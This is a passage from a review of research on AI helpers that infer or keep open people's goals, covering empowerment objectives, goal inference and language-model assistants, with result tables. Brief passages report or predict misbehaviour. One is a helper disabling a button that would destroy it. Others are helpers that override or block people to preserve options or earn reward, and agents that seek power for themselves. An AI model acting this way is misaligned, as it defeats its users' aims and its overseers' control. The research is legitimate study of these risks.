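Those failures came from a deadlock. A helper that was wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes moved a block onto it. The person walked up to the block and waited in the next cell. Waiting gave the helper no new information, so it left the block in place, and neither moved until time ran out. An empowerment helper would move the block, because a block beside the person limits where they can go.

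The deadlock arises partly from how this helper models the person. When every cell is a candidate goal, the true goal is on the list, so a helper that expected people to wait beside a blocked goal could learn from the waiting. If the true goal is missing from the list, no amount of evidence can reveal it. Empowerment is therefore most attractive when the list may be wrong. When the list was short and correct, empowerment took nearly twice as many steps from the centre as goal inference.

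Du and colleagues also recruited 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls. It couldn't see the flags, but during training it earned a reward when the craft landed between them. Each person played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that also earned an empowerment bonus. Because true empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, the bonus measured how much the craft's final position varied across ten random simulated flights.

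Participants landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. But both copilots were rewarded for landing, so the study shows that empowerment can improve help with a task, not that it can replace the task's goal. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. Landing ends the craft's movement, so a copilot rewarded mainly for future movement has little incentive to allow it.

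### Learning from what the person does

To compute empowerment, a helper has to know which actions the person could take and simulate the effects of those actions. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) instead use a quantity they call choice, which a helper can in principle estimate by watching. The simplest version counts the states the person might reach within a given number of steps, judging by the person's behaviour. Another version uses H(S | s), the entropy of the person's future state S given the current state s, which also reflects how likely each future state is.

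Choice leaves out the second term of the empowerment formula, so when actions have random effects, it can be high for someone who has little control. Someone sliding on ice could end up in many places, and all of them count toward choice even if the person can't steer.

The researchers tested this on small grids in which a simulated person wanted an apple. In one, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the other, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. A helper that looked far enough ahead, and gave enough weight to the future, held the door open in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second. A helper with a short horizon could instead block the entrance to the dead end, which kept the person where they had more places to go but also kept them from the apple.

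The method from Du and colleagues had similar trouble. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and none worked in both grids. It opened the door only at 3 steps, but at both 3 and 12 steps it blocked the dead end.

In a larger grid, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained only to increase its partner's choice helped the partner about as much as one trained with a reward for apples. In a game of tag, three helpers also trained to increase choice learned to shield a simulated person from pursuers. They did better than helpers that shared the person's reward, perhaps because choice gave them feedback at every step, while the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the person.

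These larger tests used a simplified measure, the uncertainty about the person's next action. The researchers calculated it directly from the simulated person's policy, which a helper wouldn't have for a real person. It also gives a low score to people who know what they want. In cell 4 of the corridor, someone who wants the parcel has 1.20 bits of choice at β = 1 but only 0.64 at β = 2, because their next step is more predictable. A helper that maximised this measure would have a reason to keep people undecided.

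Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure how much the person's actions matter, given how the person and the helper really behave. They call this *effective empowerment*. Their program learns to predict later states in two ways, once with knowledge of the person's current action and once without it. It then compares the two predictions:

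log P(later state | state, person's action) − log P(later state | state)

If knowing that the person stepped right doubles the probability of the place they later reach, the log probability of that place rises by one bit. The helper learns by trial and error to make this increase large on average.

They also prove that effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum expected reward, averaged over many possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over the states, every state can be reached, and the helper looks far enough ahead. This is some reassurance for a designer whose helper will meet many people with varied goals, but much less for one person with an unusual goal.

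Myers and colleagues tested their program on versions of the trapped-person grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it did about as well as the earlier empowerment method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did significantly better, while the earlier method did worse than a helper that moved at random. They then tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooking game, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

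| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new program scored best in every kitchen, but this is weak evidence against inference in general, because the version tested here did worse than random in two of the three. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the helper learned to wait for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. This followed the person's lead and gave their action more effect, but it may not have been the quickest way to make a meal.

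### An assistant that stops at decisions

Some of the same researchers have applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. A long suggestion often starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

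The method starts at a random point in an existing program, where a language model estimates the probability of longer and longer stretches of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of 0.81, so the assistant learns to write them. Adding the third lowers the probability to about 0.41, so it learns to leave that piece to the programmer. The link to empowerment is approximate. If an observer can easily predict what someone will type, typing it reveals little about how the program will turn out.

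Eighteen people each worked on a programming problem with this assistant and with an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They didn't know which was which.

| Result | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
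| suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but they could come partly from training on programs, or from fewer and shorter suggestions, rather than from the rule about where to stop. Better evidence for the rule comes from tests in which a language model played the programmer. Its average success rate was almost three times as high with this assistant as with one trained on the same programs without the rule. Every problem came from competitive programming, where the task is fixed and the programs are short, so the results may not carry over to ordinary software.

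User approval is also an imperfect measure of whether an assistant empowers people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users approved more of conversations with greater potential to disempower them, though severe cases were rare. The paper recommends that developers build assistants to support people's empowerment, because training on short-term approval may undermine it.

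### Options the person doesn't want

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues point out that a family who decide to have a child will have fewer places to go on holiday, and that an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one. The hovering copilot and the blocked dead end are smaller examples of an assistant preserving options that a person wants to give up.

The same problem arises in the corridor. Suppose the person is sitting quietly in the chair, the door takes one step to open or close, and the helper looks seven steps ahead. With the door closed, the person can reach eight different states: standing in any of the seven cells, or standing in cell 7 with the door open. If the helper opens the door first, the person can reach nine, because they also have time to pick up the parcel. Empowerment rises from 3 bits to 3.17, so the helper opens the door and lets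 in the noise.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. For example, one control panel might set a lamp to any of 16 colours (4 bits of influence), while another opens or closes a door (1 bit). A helper that maximises empowerment provides the lamp panel even if everyone needs the door and is indifferent to the lamp's colour. In simulations of random one-step worlds, empowerment was correlated with a measure based on attaining goals, but the two agreed on the best state only about as often as a coin flip would.

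One reply is to count goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider each goal a person might have and ask how likely they would be to reach it if they tried. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a formula of this kind from a list of desirable properties:

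power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the probability of reaching goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all possible goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Squaring favours reliable options. For example, two actions that each lead to a different certain outcome give 1 bit of power. If each action instead leads to one of two outcomes at random, with four different outcomes in all, power falls to 0, but empowerment is still 1 bit.

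The two measures give conflicting results for the door when the person in the chair has only two possible goals, the parcel and quiet, and the discount is 1 per cent per step.

| Door | Empowerment, seven steps ahead | Power over the two goals |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 3.00 bits | 0.89 bits |
| open | 3.17 bits | 0.71 bits |

An open door brings the parcel one step closer but puts quiet 13 steps away, so the helper now leaves it closed.

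The formula also penalises having too many options, because people then make mistakes in choosing. For a person who chooses by a softmax rule with β = 2, the best menu has about six options. With 20, they would pick the option they wanted only 28 per cent of the time.

In a gridworld test, Heitzig and Potham had a helper learn to increase the power of one simulated person behind a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. The demonstration is useful, but nearly every goal in that grid calls for the same help.

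Under this reply, the helper again needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, although it no longer needs to know which goal is the true one. If the list for the corridor contained only the parcel, opening the door would look helpful again. There is also a safety problem, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. They predict that a helper will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help.

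### Whose options

A designer also has to decide whose empowerment the agent should increase. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to increase their own empowerment and found that this could lead them to build a house in the survival game *Crafter*. An assistant with the same objective would have a reason to seek power for itself, a risk that Ellis and colleagues mention.

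Even a helper that counts only the person's empowerment can harm others. In grids with two simulated people, Yang and colleagues found that helping one often disempowered the other. They also used these grids to compare empowerment with goal inference. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with a helper that acted at random.

| What the helper could do | Helper maximised the person's empowerment | Helper inferred the person's goal |
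|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives did not differ significantly in the first two rows, but when the helper had more abilities, empowerment did much less harm than goal inference. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring helper froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with reaching the inferred goal. The empowerment helper already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

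The helper still harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and then stood on the goal. In another, the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the helper left them there because the person it was helping never needed to go to that corner.

The helper could instead maximise the sum of the empowerment of the person it assists and that of the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the assisted person reached significantly fewer goals.

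Simply adding up people's power also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham therefore use a formula that protects those who have least. In one version, if two people each have a single choice between two outcomes, nothing the helper could give one of them would justify taking away the other's choice. The formula contains a value judgement about this trade-off, and some designers would make a different one.

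### Combining empowerment with inference

Each approach has its strengths, so a helper could use both. Du and colleagues note that their deadlocked helper could have escaped by switching to empowerment. Puig and colleagues designed their household helper to range between help that suits any goal and plans for a specific one, depending on how uncertain it is about the goal.

Heitzig and Potham propose a more gradual mixture, in which the helper weights each possible goal by its posterior probability. Suppose the person in the corridor has just stepped from cell 4 to cell 5, and the door is closed. The table gives the weighted average of C(g)², using the same discount as before.

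| Weight on the parcel | Door left closed | Door opened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, ignoring the step | 0.923 | 0.888 |
| 0.88, using the posterior | 0.923 | 0.929 |

The helper opens the door only because of the evidence from the person's step, and even then opening it is only narrowly the better choice. A designer could control how quickly the weights respond to the person's actions. If they respond slowly, the helper mostly keeps options open. If they respond quickly, it behaves like an ordinary goal-inferring assistant and can again become almost certain of the wrong goal.

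## Helpers trained by reinforcement learning and helpers built on language models

Most of the helpers described so far start from a formula for how people act, such as the softmax policy. A helper can also learn to infer intentions without one, through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The designer hides the goal from the helper and rewards it whenever the person makes progress. In the corridor, a helper trained this way might learn to open the door after the person takes two steps to the right, because doing so has usually been rewarded. The designer doesn't have to build in the assumption that people walk towards what they want, and the helper never has to calculate a posterior.

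Training can take millions of games, far more than real people could play. A program therefore has to play the person's part, and the helper learns to interpret that program's actions.

### Learning from a partner who knows the goal

In an early version of this idea, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two programs together, a simulated person and a helper, on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only the simulated person knew which kind to collect. Each object of the right kind earned both programs a point, and each of the wrong kind lost them both a point. A game lasted ten steps.

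The simulated person's movements were the helper's only clue, so it had to learn to remember them to score well. To check this, the researchers also trained a helper without memory. The table gives the average joint score.

| Helper | Moving is free for the simulated person | Each move loses 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| with memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| knows the right kind from the start | 4.9 | 4.0 |

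In games where moving lost points, the simulated person learned to do very little and leave the collecting to the helper, which earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The simulated person took a single step in one recorded game and stood still in another, and both times the helper collected the right objects. Standing still was informative here because the two programs had learned together what it meant, whereas an observer learns nothing from seeing a softmax person stand still in cell 4 of the corridor.

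The helper also learned to look for information. When each program could see only one cell around it, the helper walked beside the simulated person until a move revealed the right kind of object, then went off to collect objects. In another version there was one object, and the helper already knew the right kind in half of the games, so the simulated person couldn't tell whether it needed a hint. A helper that didn't know asked by stepping into the simulated person's view, and the simulated person then moved one cell closer only if the object was worth collecting. A Q-MDP helper would never move just to get information, but a helper rewarded over whole games can learn that the information is worth a step.

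Ten participants then took the simulated person's place, in a version where the helper saw the grid as an image. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the helper, a significant improvement, but the helper scored 4.6 with the program it had trained with. In 12 per cent of games with participants, it inferred the wrong kind of object. Without those games, the average was 4.7, so the helper's main difficulty was inferring what people wanted rather than working alongside them. It had probably learned habits with its training partner that people don't share. In the version with a limited view, for example, each pair of programs tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, which differed from pair to pair.

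In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) avoided private habits of this sort by training the simulated people before the helper and separately from it. The four simulated people were unaware of the helper, and each headed for a different goal on a seven-by-seven grid with an L-shaped wall. The helper watched the first four steps of four earlier games, then saw a new layout and decided once whether to open a shortcut through the wall, which carried a small penalty.

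Some helpers first trained on recordings, either by predicting the simulated person's next action or by identifying that person's goal. A higher (less negative) return means the simulated person arrived sooner.

| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| always opens it | −5.19 |
| sees only the new layout | −4.82 |
| watches earlier games, no practice | −4.66 |
| watches, after practising on next actions | −4.59 |
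| watches, after practising on goals | −4.59 |
| knows the goal | −4.48 |

Practice at predicting actions was as useful as practice at naming goals, and it closed about two thirds of the gap between a helper that saw only the layout and one that knew the goal. This is encouraging because it is much easier to record what people do than to find out what they want. The helper summarised each simulated person's behaviour in two numbers. Even without practice, these numbers formed a separate cluster for each goal, although nobody had told the helper that there were goals. However, it only had to tell apart four simulated people whose goals never changed.

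### When the helper learns to do nothing

In Woodward and colleagues' game, guessing between the two kinds of object loses nothing on average. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests what happens when guessing is harmful and when the goal changes during a game. A simulated person and a helper share a grid of 32 by 32 cells, a tenth of which contain blocks in three colours. One colour is the goal at any moment, and only the simulated person knows which. The goal colour has about a 2 per cent chance of changing at each step. Both agents score when either walks onto a block.

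The helper learned by *independent proximal policy optimisation*, a standard method in which each agent learns on its own and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Its learned behaviour depended on the average value of a random block.

| Goal colour | Other colours | Average for a random block | What the helper learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | to collect every block it could |
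| +2 | −1 | 0 | to favour the goal colour, with mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | to avoid all blocks |

All three helpers did worse than a simple unlearned rule of going to the nearest block of whatever colour the simulated person last collected. This rule works because, ten steps after the person collects a block, the chance that its colour is the goal is still at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.8. Even with the harshest rewards, another block of that colour is then worth about 0.6 points on average. The learning method therefore failed to find evidence that was available to the helper.

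The likely reason is that an untrained helper seldom collects the right colour shortly after the simulated person does, and it would have to do so often to discover copying by accident. Most of the blocks it tries lose points, so it learns to avoid blocks before it learns to tell them apart.

Further tests support this explanation. In one set, both agents knew the goal colour, so the helper had nothing to infer. The researchers varied whether the penalty for wrong blocks applied from the start or grew gradually, and whether the helper was also trained to name the goal colour. These are the final joint scores, averaged over three training runs.

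| Penalty for wrong blocks | With the naming exercise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| introduced gradually | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| in full from the start | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Even agents that knew the goal gave up collecting blocks if mistakes were penalised heavily from the beginning, much like the household helper that Cao and colleagues penalised for unnecessary help from the start. When the researchers hid the goal from the helper again, introducing the penalty gradually was no longer enough. The helper explored while mistakes went unpenalised and stopped collecting once the penalty began. Extra rewards for getting close to the right blocks didn't solve the problem either. The most promising remedy was to train the helper with the goal visible and then hide it, which gave better scores than training from scratch.

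Surprisingly, a helper whose partner never changed goals did not score significantly better than one whose partner's goal had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of changing at every step. So the main obstacle in *ColorGrid* seems to be learning to risk helping at all, rather than keeping up with a changing goal. The evidence is thin, because the researchers chose to run many experiments with few repetitions, and they compared the three reward schemes using a single training run for each.

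### Separating the guess from the action

The goals in these grids are few and simple. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game that is based on the building game Minecraft and has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees a transparent plan of the house. The person and the helper build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten types of block (counting air), and the helper has more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change to the building earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

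Proximal policy optimisation failed here too, producing a helper that built essentially none of the house. The researchers give much the same explanation as for the coloured blocks, that early in training the helper learns most clearly that placing and breaking blocks is usually wrong. They got it to build 7 per cent of the house by rewarding it only for its own blocks and adding an exercise in placing the right ones. They also warn that this reward could be dangerous, because a helper could earn more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

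Their own program, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four things: promising actions for the helper, an estimate of the score still to come, the person's likely next action, and the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house. The program then searches for a good action by simulating the game many times:

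1. It picks an action for the helper, favouring ones that look good or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws the person's action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, and uses the network to estimate how the rest of the game would go.

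Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a cell should contain a brick. Placing one there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At a probability of 0.5, placing a brick is worth nothing on average, so waiting or working elsewhere may be better. This calculation makes the helper cautious, so it doesn't have to learn caution from thousands of losses with unclear causes. The network's prediction of the house also improves faster, because training compares it with the real plan after each round of games.

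With a simulated person at houses neither program had seen in training, the results were as follows.

| Helper | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house the helper built |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

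The last row shows that the helper needs the search only while it is learning. Afterwards it can act on the network's first suggestion, which saves time when it has to keep pace with someone.

Training still required a program to play the person, and the choice of program mattered a good deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 games and compared several kinds of model with the recordings. Two models learned to build as efficiently as possible, one with some randomness that makes it roughly a softmax policy. Others imitated the recordings. A third kind planned ahead but stayed close to what the imitating model would do. The prediction error in the table is lower when a model assigns more probability to what people did.

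| Model of the person | Prediction error | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| efficient, roughly softmax | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| efficient, with search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| imitates recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| imitates and plans | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| real participants | – | 42% | 95% |

The efficient models built far too quickly and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly because its small mistakes accumulated. The combination came close to people in both speed and individual actions. When the researchers trained a helper with each model and tested it with all the others, the combined models produced the best helpers and the efficient ones the worst. The softmax formula may be good enough for modelling someone crossing a small grid, but these results are a reason not to rely on it for longer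 tasks.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two helpers trained by imitation. One learned to predict what the person would do next without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other was trained further to copy an expert human helper. A simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone. The imitation-trained helpers saved only 4 or 5 of those actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. The recordings of the expert came from only nine games, though, and a much larger collection might have produced a much better copy.

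After a practice round, sixteen participants then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copy of the expert, and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated the copy's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero dug out the foundations once a participant had outlined them. When it built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It had learned to treat a broken block as a correction, without being programmed to, because broken blocks were usually corrections in training.

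### Rewarding a language model for its explanations

AssistanceZero's training depends on knowing the real plan for every house. Records of people's behaviour at home don't come with a list of what they wanted. MindZero, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, trains a language model to infer goals without any such labels. The model sees what a person has done so far and lists several possible goals, g₁ to gₙ, with probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Its reward is

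Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum is high when the listed goals are plausible in themselves and would make the person's actions likely. The second part is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is highest when the model spreads them evenly. The actions take the place of the missing labels, so a guess is good if it explains the actions.

The corridor shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the person has taken one step right from cell 4, with β = 1 and equal priors. The step has a probability of 0.67 if they want the parcel and 0.09 if they want quiet. The table gives the reward for three possible answers, using natural logarithms.

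| Probability the model gives the parcel | Reward without entropy | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.10 | −1.41 |
| 0.88 | −1.34 | −0.97 |
| 1.00 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

Without the entropy term, the best answer is to be certain of the parcel after a single step. With it, the best answer is 0.88, exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. Training therefore pushes the model towards the result of inverse planning, and once trained it produces its answer in one pass without planning for every goal. (This assumes that the listed goals are all different. Otherwise, the model could earn extra entropy by listing its favourite twice.)

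In the household task that Puig and colleagues had used for their planner, removing parts of the reward reduced the speedup for a simulated person, as expected. The speedup fell from 19.1 to 5.2 per cent without the entropy term, because the model settled on one goal too early. It fell only to 17.0 per cent without the judgement of which goals were plausible. That judgement stops the model from exploiting the reward by including every object in the home in the person's goal, which would make almost any action look purposeful.

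On the grid, a planning program supplied the probability of each action. In the household, a large language model, Qwen3-235B, supplied both probabilities. The table compares speedups for simulated people. Models labeled "4B" and "8B" have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The versions used on the grid could also process images.

| Model that infers the goal | Grid | Household |
|---|---|---|
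| Qwen 4B, before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 4B, after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B model, after MindZero training | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 235B | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

In the household test, the trained 4B model helped better than the model that had judged its guesses, which was about sixty times its size. But its lead over Gemini-3-Flash was small, and the test used only 16 episodes.

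The large models' zeros on the grid, which came from guesses that kept changing, need more careful interpretation. The researchers told MindZero's models, but not the large models, that the simulated person always goes to the nearer of the two blocks first. The test also had only 20 layouts, and all the large models had to answer without extended reasoning.

More reasoning might not have helped GPT-5.2. In a separate test, models watched part of a path on the same kind of grid and chose between two answers about the person's goal. GPT-5.2 was right 50.7 per cent of the time, about chance, and extended reasoning did not change its score. Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.7 per cent and the trained 4B model 95.0. Extended reasoning did raise GPT-5.2's score on questions about a household, from 65.0 to 73.5 per cent. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores may not reflect what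 current models can do.

With 12 real participants in the household task, Gemini-3-Flash gave a speedup of 23.4 per cent and the trained 4B model gave 19.7 per cent, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). The untrained 4B model averaged 2.6 per cent and slowed participants down in two of the four tasks. MindZero's advantage in a home is therefore mostly practical, because a small model that someone could run on their own equipment helps about as much as a large commercial one.

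### How language models use evidence

A helper's estimate of the person's goal needs to improve as the person acts, and not all language models' estimates do. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an older method that counts *landmarks*, the steps that every route to a goal must include. The models were given written descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, with some or all of an agent's actions and a list of possible goals. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place.

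| Share of the actions visible | Landmark method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 44% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 69% | 36% | 45% | 77% |
| 100% | 99% | 45% | 79% | 97% |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, apparently because it relied on which goals sounded plausible. GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in the MindZero comparison, did use the evidence but still fell well short of the landmark method. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, nearly matched that method when it saw the whole plan. Its 67 per cent in the first row overstates its accuracy, since it typically named about five goals as tied. The models may also have done worse because the required format made them give their scores before explaining them.

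Worked examples can make a large difference. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) adapts the maze of doors, keys and gems from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. A simulated person moves a few cells and makes a request that may leave something out. The helper has to work out which gem the person wants and plan how to get it. In one maze, the person stops by a red door and asks for a red key "for this door". A second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so a good helper brings two keys.

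The researchers tested three language models on 20 such problems and gave ten problems each to 52 participants. Participants and models received the same two examples with explanations. In a second condition, the models received seven examples with step-by-step reasoning and some extra advice.

| Who inferred the goal | Right goal, two examples | Right goal, seven examples | Best plan, seven examples |
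|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| participants | 80% | – | – |

With seven examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as participants, who produced the best plan 71 per cent of the time. With two examples, the same number participants had, both models did worse than participants, although the difference for DeepSeek-R1 was not quite statistically significant. A single problem changes a model's score by 5 percentage points, so small gaps in the table mean little. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

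GPT-4o often failed to recognise when a request needed no interpretation. With two examples, it classified all 20 requests as unclear, although eight were clear. With seven examples, it still misclassified five of the eight clear ones. A helper with this tendency might look for hidden meanings in a plain request, or keep asking questions the person has already answered.

A model may also infer the right goal but fail to act well on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what language models can report about their partners with what the models themselves can do. Several agents, all of them programs, share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may have to realise that a partner in another room can't see that a cupboard is now open. At the end, each agent answers questions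 about what the others know.

In the headline result, none of the seven models completed any task in the hard half in all three attempts, although they answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average. A fairer comparison uses the average success of a single attempt for both tasks and questions.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions right | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions right |
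|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, every model in the table answered correctly much more often than it acted correctly. The two Gemini models showed the reverse on the standard tasks, so the gap doesn't hold for language models in general. The hard tasks are hard partly because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. But the researchers accepted a task only if agents could complete it once they all had the same information, so the failures don't come only from trouble moving around the house. In most of the failures they examined, an agent withheld something a partner needed, ignored a limit on what a partner could do, or wasted its messages. A helper has to use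 both what partners know and what they want, but the test focuses more on what they know.

Giving the language model only part of the job can make a helper's behaviour more reliable. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, where a robot arm and a human participant built a structure together from nine pieces in a 4 by 4 by 4 grid. Each partner knew only how the finished structure should look from their own side. For each view the participant might have been given, a language model predicted what the participant would do, then compared this with what they had done. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planning program. Ordinary code checked that each of the robot's moves was physically possible.

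Participants trusted this robot more, and needed fewer steps with it, than with a version that made no inference about their view or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The study is a pilot with only five participants, all graduate students, and it did not test silent help because they could talk to the robot. But it suggests that the robot could learn something from where people put the pieces that it did not learn from conversation alone.

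## How people and helpers adjust to each other without messages

A person who knows that a helper is watching has a reason to act differently. The helper may learn something useful from a less direct route, and the resulting help can be worth more than the extra steps.

### Teaching by example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not always the person's best policy in an assistance game, even when the helper expects the person to act that way. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

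Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because staples are slightly more valuable. The robot could then conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so it would use the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. This choice is better for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

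The researchers also tested teaching on a grid. For the first half of each game, a simulated person steered a robot while a learning program watched. The program then took over from a random cell. The value of each cell depended on how close it was to several fixed points, some attractive and some unattractive. A simulated person acting as if alone went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the program learned where that cell was and little else. A simulated person who was teaching chose the path with the highest value of

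(reward along the path) − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between the features of this path and the average features of the paths that someone with these preferences would take. The number η sets how much teaching matters compared with immediate reward. In the example shown, the teaching path visits both good areas on the map.

Over 500 random sets of preferences, the program lost less reward and estimated the preferences more accurately after observing the teaching paths (p < 0.0001 for every measure). It was easiest to teach when it modelled the simulated person as moderately reliable. A program that models the person's behaviour as random learns nothing from a path, and one that models it as perfect can't distinguish between preferences that lead to the same best path.

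The simulation is good evidence that people would benefit from teaching, but not that they do teach, because the simulated person knew exactly how the program learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will start to teach. They also show that a computer can find the best pair of policies by planning for an imagined coordinator who instructs both players before the game, though they concede that real people and robots can't arrange this in advance.

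### Reading an action as chosen to inform

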